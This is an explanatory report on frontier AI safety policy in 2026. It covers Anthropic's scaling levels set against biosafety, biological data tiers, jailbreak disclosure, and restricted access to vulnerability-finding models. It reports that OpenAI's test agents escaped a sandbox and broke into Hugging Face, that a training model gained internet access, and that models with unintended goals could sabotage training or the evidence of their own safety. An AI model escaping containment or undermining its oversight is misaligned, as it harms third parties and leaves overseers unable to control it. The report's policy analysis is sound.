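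Reaching the threshold calls for measures that include ambitious research on security, a log of all critical AI development activity, and an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but it does not by itself stop training. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the first policy, by contrast, would have required a pause if the protections for the next level were missing.

### Biological data and design tools

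Some biology models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA by predicting the next letter. Scientists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. They wanted to publish the weights without giving everyone a tool for working on such viruses. The model did poorly on human viruses in their tests, as they intended. They still trained it on the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria, which researchers hope to use against drug-resistant infections.

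Leaving out data also makes a model less helpful to scientists who study human viruses to make vaccines. The omission may not be permanent either, because anyone can train an open-weight model further. Later tests by other researchers found that the gap in Evo 2's knowledge could be partly closed.

In 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that biological data be graded into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Most data would stay open to everyone. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could teach a model what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and approved researchers would work with it on secure computers.

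This proposal resembles biosafety more closely than Anthropic's levels do, because experts can examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. But it can do little about data that is already public, because published data, like published weights, cannot be recalled.

Other proposals concern biological design tools, which are programs that suggest new proteins or genomes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, favours managed access, in which developers leave low-risk tools open and check who is asking for riskier ones. OpenAI similarly restricts its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. But many design tools come from university groups, which rarely have staff to check applicants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

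### How far the comparison with biosafety holds

Anthropic at first used one scale to rate both how dangerous a model was and how strong its protections were, so people spoke of an "ASL-3 model" as well as ASL-3 security. In October 2024 it separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they require, much as biosafety separates risk groups from biosafety levels.

The World Health Organization moved away from fixed biosafety levels in 2020, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made a similar change. Anthropic likewise found that lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and its new approach has the same weakness, which is that it depends more on the assessor.

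The comparison is weaker because less is known about the hazard. Ebola virus already exists, and doctors have recorded how it spreads and how often it kills. Anthropic's higher levels are for systems that nobody has built, which Anthropic compared in its 2023 policy to "building the airplane while flying it". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may only have prompted the model badly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

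Showing that a model had not crossed a threshold became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it liked. It therefore published a separate report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work.

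Public bodies define biosafety levels, and a local committee that includes outsiders reviews how each laboratory applies them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether to proceed. The company's policy requires an outside review only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

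Under self-assessment, a company can change a deadline it has missed. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this, then extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushed tests are worse, is plausible, but a biological laboratory that missed an inspection date could not change the inspection schedule itself.

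According to GovAI, policies like Anthropic's provided a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but mostly lets them choose the thresholds.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

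OpenAI's rules for its customers could not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. Another company was harmed while OpenAI was still finding out what its agents could do. Containment therefore has to work before a model is released, and before the tests meant to determine what containment it needs.

Viruses have escaped from laboratories too, as SARS did in Beijing. But unlike a virus, an AI agent trying to complete a task can test one way out after another, so a sandbox that holds a weak model may fail with a stronger one.

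OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a group of machines that is entirely cut off from the internet. It also limits each model's privileges and separates the model's work from the underlying computer. To find weaknesses first, staff have OpenAI's strongest models try to break out.

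On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system covers all research projects, so it doesn't rely on each team's own off switch.

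### Rules for internal use

Critics argue that rules tied to public release come too late, because employees may already have used the model for months, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The model may also help train its successor and produce the evidence that the successor is safe. Anthropic's policy lists this as a danger, because a model with unintended goals could interfere with both the training and the evidence.

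The developers largely accept the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. The report says that such unintended goals are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

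Anthropic's reports must cover an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of public models. This applies at least to models that do large-scale research without human help. Anthropic has 30 days after judging that a model could pose such risks to publish its analysis, so outsiders may learn of them only after staff have begun using the model.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. It monitors all internal uses in which a model operates other software. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should document the safety of any advanced training run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI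 conceded that it could not yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those in these industries.

All these reviews take place inside the companies. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz relays this criticism and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but they don't oblige it to do so in future.

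On 30 November Amodei proposed rules that would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security, after finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

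## 2025 and 2026: restricting models that find software flaws

Outsiders who find flaws in an AI developer's models may not know how to report them. In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed handling such flaws through coordinated disclosure. By 2026 developers had models that could find flaws in other people's software, and had to decide who could use those models.

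### Reporting flaws in AI models

Many flaws in AI models are jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, and said some people shared jailbreaks on social media. His group's main proposals, according to MIT News, were a standard report form, support from large AI companies for outsiders who submit reports, and a system for sharing reports between companies. Sharing would help if a jailbreak worked on several companies' models, much as the DNS flaw of 2008 affected products from many vendors.

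Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard promise that its customers can make not to take legal action against people who test their AI systems in good faith, and to exempt those people from some of their terms of service (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March OpenAI (2026) began a public bounty programme for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Researchers have built a working demonstration of a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after trying out their ideas with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

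Jailbreaks still have a lower status than software flaws. OpenAI excludes them from its policy on CVE numbers and asks people to report them through separate channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. They added that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If so, private reporting suits hosted models well, although nobody can send the fix to every copy of an open-weight model.

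### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI expected AI to find many more flaws in ordinary software, and in June 2025 it published *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a policy for reporting them to the software's makers. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to release it to the public.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

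Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working exploits. Anthropic tested this on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic concluded that such models greatly reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs.

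Anthropic wanted to let people use the model's other abilities while blocking dangerous security work, but it did not yet have safeguards that could do this. This is the conflation problem again, because defenders and attackers want the same thing from the model. Anthropic also expected other companies to catch up, so withholding the model could give defenders only limited extra time.

### Project Glasswing

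Anthropic used that time to give selected defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

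In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This reach is the main argument for starting with large organisations, because a fix to widely used software protects its users whether or not they know about the model.

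Anthropic declined to name the new members, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### What the models found, and how much of it people fixed

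Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and privately reports flaws to the people who maintain each project, who are often volunteers. According to a May update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's policy is to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner.

Until then, Anthropic keeps the name of the project and the type of flaw secret. It publishes a dated hash of its description of each finding. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different string. Once Anthropic has sent the report to the maintainer, it adds the finding's status, discovery date and severity ratings. When it publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered the text, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The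 check shows that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

The table compares Anthropic's (2026) totals for 2 November with figures from 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
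|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that human experts had reviewed | 1,752, all of which the model had rated high or critical | 6,376 |
| Findings the experts confirmed | 1,587 of those | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The experts, mostly from six outside security firms, confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they had reviewed by November. This rate may not hold for the 31,590 they had not reviewed, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some may be false alarms. In November it lowered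 three of its totals after discovering that many findings described the same flaw.

Mythos Preview also tends to rate flaws as more serious than people do. By May it had rated 1,752 findings as high or critical, and reviewers agreed with the rating for 1,094 of them, or 62 per cent.

### OpenAI's verified defenders

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI offered it through trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. The Standard reported that the programme included thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but that only its highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

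In August OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its programme for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen security requests from the public. Daybreak Red provides models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as developing exploits. The public version of Sol completed 1.5 per cent, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent. Removing the filters made little difference on this test because Sol had learned to refuse such requests. Blue is probably more useful for routine defensive work that the filters block by mistake, but the test did not measure this.

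Members of both tiers must prove their identity, accept monitoring and confirm that they will use the model only for authorised work. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that keeps out someone who has only a stolen password.

In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in hacking and began to release it, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and OpenAI said it would limit access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

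On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA reported that access would expand to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training matters because vetting a customer does not stop a model from attacking the wrong target, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

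OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, but the reasons for restricting access are different in biology. Security teams can use early access to patch a flaw before attackers find it, which removes the flaw from every updated computer. Biologists have no equivalent way to remove a human weakness to a virus, so a restriction in biology has to last longer or rely more on keeping out people who might misuse the model.

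### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Fable 5 blocked security work that could serve either attack or defence. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might also block some legitimate work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic took both versions offline to comply with the government's directive, and even Glasswing partners lost access, Red Hot Cyber reported.

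The later versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, differ only in their safeguards, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Pairing models this way avoids a problem with GPT-2's smaller versions, which were worse at harmless tasks too. A member of the public can use all of Fable's abilities for tasks such as translation or accounting.

In August Anthropic added a third option, which gives people the model's results without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's own code, lists flaws and suggests fixes, but does not let the customer ask for an exploit. This is a sensible compromise for a company's private code, but it protects open-source software less well because anyone can get the code.

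Since 6 October, approved defenders have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier, though it includes Mythos 5.1. They need a paid subscription and must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they use security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Pro subscribers also pay separately for using Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. The company aims to answer applications within seven business days and can narrow or withdraw access later.

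Google also restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September but withheld it from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

All the models in this table are hosted, so none of their developers has given up control of the weights.

| Model | Content | Timing in 2026 | Distribution |
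|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General model with strong hacking skills | From April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same model as Mythos 5, with dual-use security work blocked | From June, with an interruption | Public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fewer blocks; some customers receive only its results | From June, with an interruption; scanning tool from August | Selected defenders; business customers for the scanning tool |
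| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer blocks | Three access tiers from October | Approved organisations and individuals |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Model trained to refuse fewer security requests | From April | Highest tiers of verified defenders |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Model trained for advanced security work | From August; all Daybreak Red customers from November | Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model that refuses advanced security requests | From September | Selected organisations, then paying customers |
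| GPT-6 Cyber | Stronger model for advanced security work | From November, in steps | Selected Daybreak Red customers first |
| GPT-Rosalind | Life sciences model | Restricted as of 2026 | Approved users |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's strongest model | From the end of September | Limited group |

### Whether the delay helped defenders

A head start protects people only if somebody writes a fix and users install it before attackers get a similar model. The evidence is best for the first step, writing the fix.

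Organisations that own their code fixed flaws in it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software in three weeks.

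Open-source projects were much slower. From 22 May to 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day, while the number with a known patch rose by about 3 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. This estimate is rough because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches released without an announcement.

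The delay also makes the 90-day disclosure deadline harder to justify. Of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at least 967 had no known patch on 2 November, well after 90 days, though the number could be lower if Anthropic has since removed some as duplicates. The vendors that Google's Project Zero deals with rarely take that long. A deadline works well on a company that could fix a flaw but would prefer to wait. If a volunteer cannot keep up, publishing on schedule gives attackers the details without producing a patch.

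Much less is known about whether fixes reach users. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and cautions that this does not mean people have installed it. Firefox users will probably get a fix soon, but a company that built an old copy of FFmpeg into its cameras may never update them.

Competitors followed quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI restricted its own strongest security models, so attackers did not immediately get them. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute estimates that the best of them trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months. If that also applies to Mythos Preview, people could download a similar model between August and November 2026, while most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known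 patch.

A head start also doesn't let defenders fix every flaw. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 vulnerabilities, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Some of these may be in newer code. But if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a head start with every new model.

The delay probably helped users of software whose makers had staff, access to a model and a quick way to distribute updates. It helped users of volunteer-maintained software less, although private reports still gave the volunteers a chance to fix flaws before attackers learned of them.

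### Patching as the limit

Finding flaws took rare skill before 2026, but Anthropic thinks progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and patch them. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them more time to design patches.

Maintainers were already busy with reports of flaws found by other people's AI tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said these reports had been obviously wrong until early 2026, when they suddenly became good. Maintainers could dismiss a bad report in a minute, but they had to act on a good one. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said he was spending hours a day on these reports.

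AI developers have started to supply fixes along with their reports of flaws. In November, OpenAI sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. OpenAI's Linux project covered 948 possible flaws in all and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is cheap for a serious flaw and a draft patch, but a maintainer still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme brings in security companies to work with maintainers on this, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

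Most of Anthropic's support has come as credits for free use of its models. It offered up to $100 million in credits at Glasswing's launch, compared with $4 million in donations, and another $35 million for open-source security in August. Projects can use the credits to have a model sort reports and draft patches, but many lack people with time to review them, and credits can't pay a volunteer to take a day off work to do it.

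### Objections and the developers' replies

Outsiders cannot check most of the claims. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records after an August update and found inconsistencies. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also mentions that Stenberg received five findings about curl, only one of which was a real vulnerability.

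Garrity's company, VulnCheck, also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells information about vulnerabilities. A withdrawn entry on the list need not be a false alarm, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description and has to publish a new hash. This weakens Garrity's argument for doubting Anthropic's high rate of confirmed findings, which is that the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. His comparison of the severity ratings is more convincing.

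Some of the claims hold up. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD patch in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

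Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Willison acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he thinks the caution was justified in this case. Anthropic also planned to charge Glasswing partners once their credits ran out, so it could still earn revenue from the restricted model. A commercial motive would not rule out a concern for safety or make the flaws any less real.

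Restricted access may also favour large firms. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to work without the model. Anthropic says it chose partners whose software many others rely on. That explains why it chose the maker of an operating system better than it explains why it chose one security company over another.

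People outside the United States have further reason to complain. CX Today reported that some banks in Britain and elsewhere were frustrated that they could not get Mythos, though Japanese banks were reportedly among those added later. The US government helps review every new applicant for Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic also considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. These security concerns are reasonable, but acting on them can exclude a hospital because of the country it is in.

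Small maintainers can apply to Anthropic for access through a separate open-source programme, and individuals can now join the lowest tier. Anthropic accepts that the early arrangement was too narrow to last. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and said it was waiting for better safeguards before releasing them more widely.

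OpenAI objected to this kind of selection from the start, saying in April that it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed verifying as many defenders as possible through automated and more objective checks. This clearly helps a small security team with no contacts at an AI company. But OpenAI still writes the rules for these checks, and it kept its strongest security models for a smaller group. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

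Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices have become more alike. Anthropic started with a short list of organisations and later opened applications to individuals, while OpenAI started with thousands of verified people and added a stricter tier. Neither company has described an independent appeal process for rejected applicants.

### The comparison with GPT-2

The Decoder compares Mythos Preview with GPT-2. In the years between, most companies relied on testing and safeguards and then released their models. Jack Clark, who was on OpenAI's policy team at the time of GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview.

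The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than in 2019. OpenAI had sample texts and surveys of readers, and it found little sign of misuse during the nine-month release. Anthropic could cite flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. Those fixes don't show how many attacks an immediate release would have caused, because nobody released an equally capable model without restrictions in April 2026.

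Defenders could also do more with the delay in releasing Mythos Preview than with the delay in releasing GPT-2. With GPT-2, OpenAI hoped that people would become more sceptical of online text, and four research institutions studied the model. Glasswing's partners could patch their software, so coordinated disclosure fits Mythos Preview much better than it fitted GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection that nobody can patch society is weaker when the danger comes from flaws in code, although technical fixes can also depend on people, and maintainers are in short supply.

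Delaying the release of GPT-2 or Mythos Preview does less good once others can build a similar model. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent. A model like Mythos Preview costs far more to build, yet Anthropic expected to be ahead of many competitors by only 6 to 12 months. OpenAI ended its delay by publishing GPT-2's weights, which it could not take back, whereas Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models on its own servers and can still withdraw that access.
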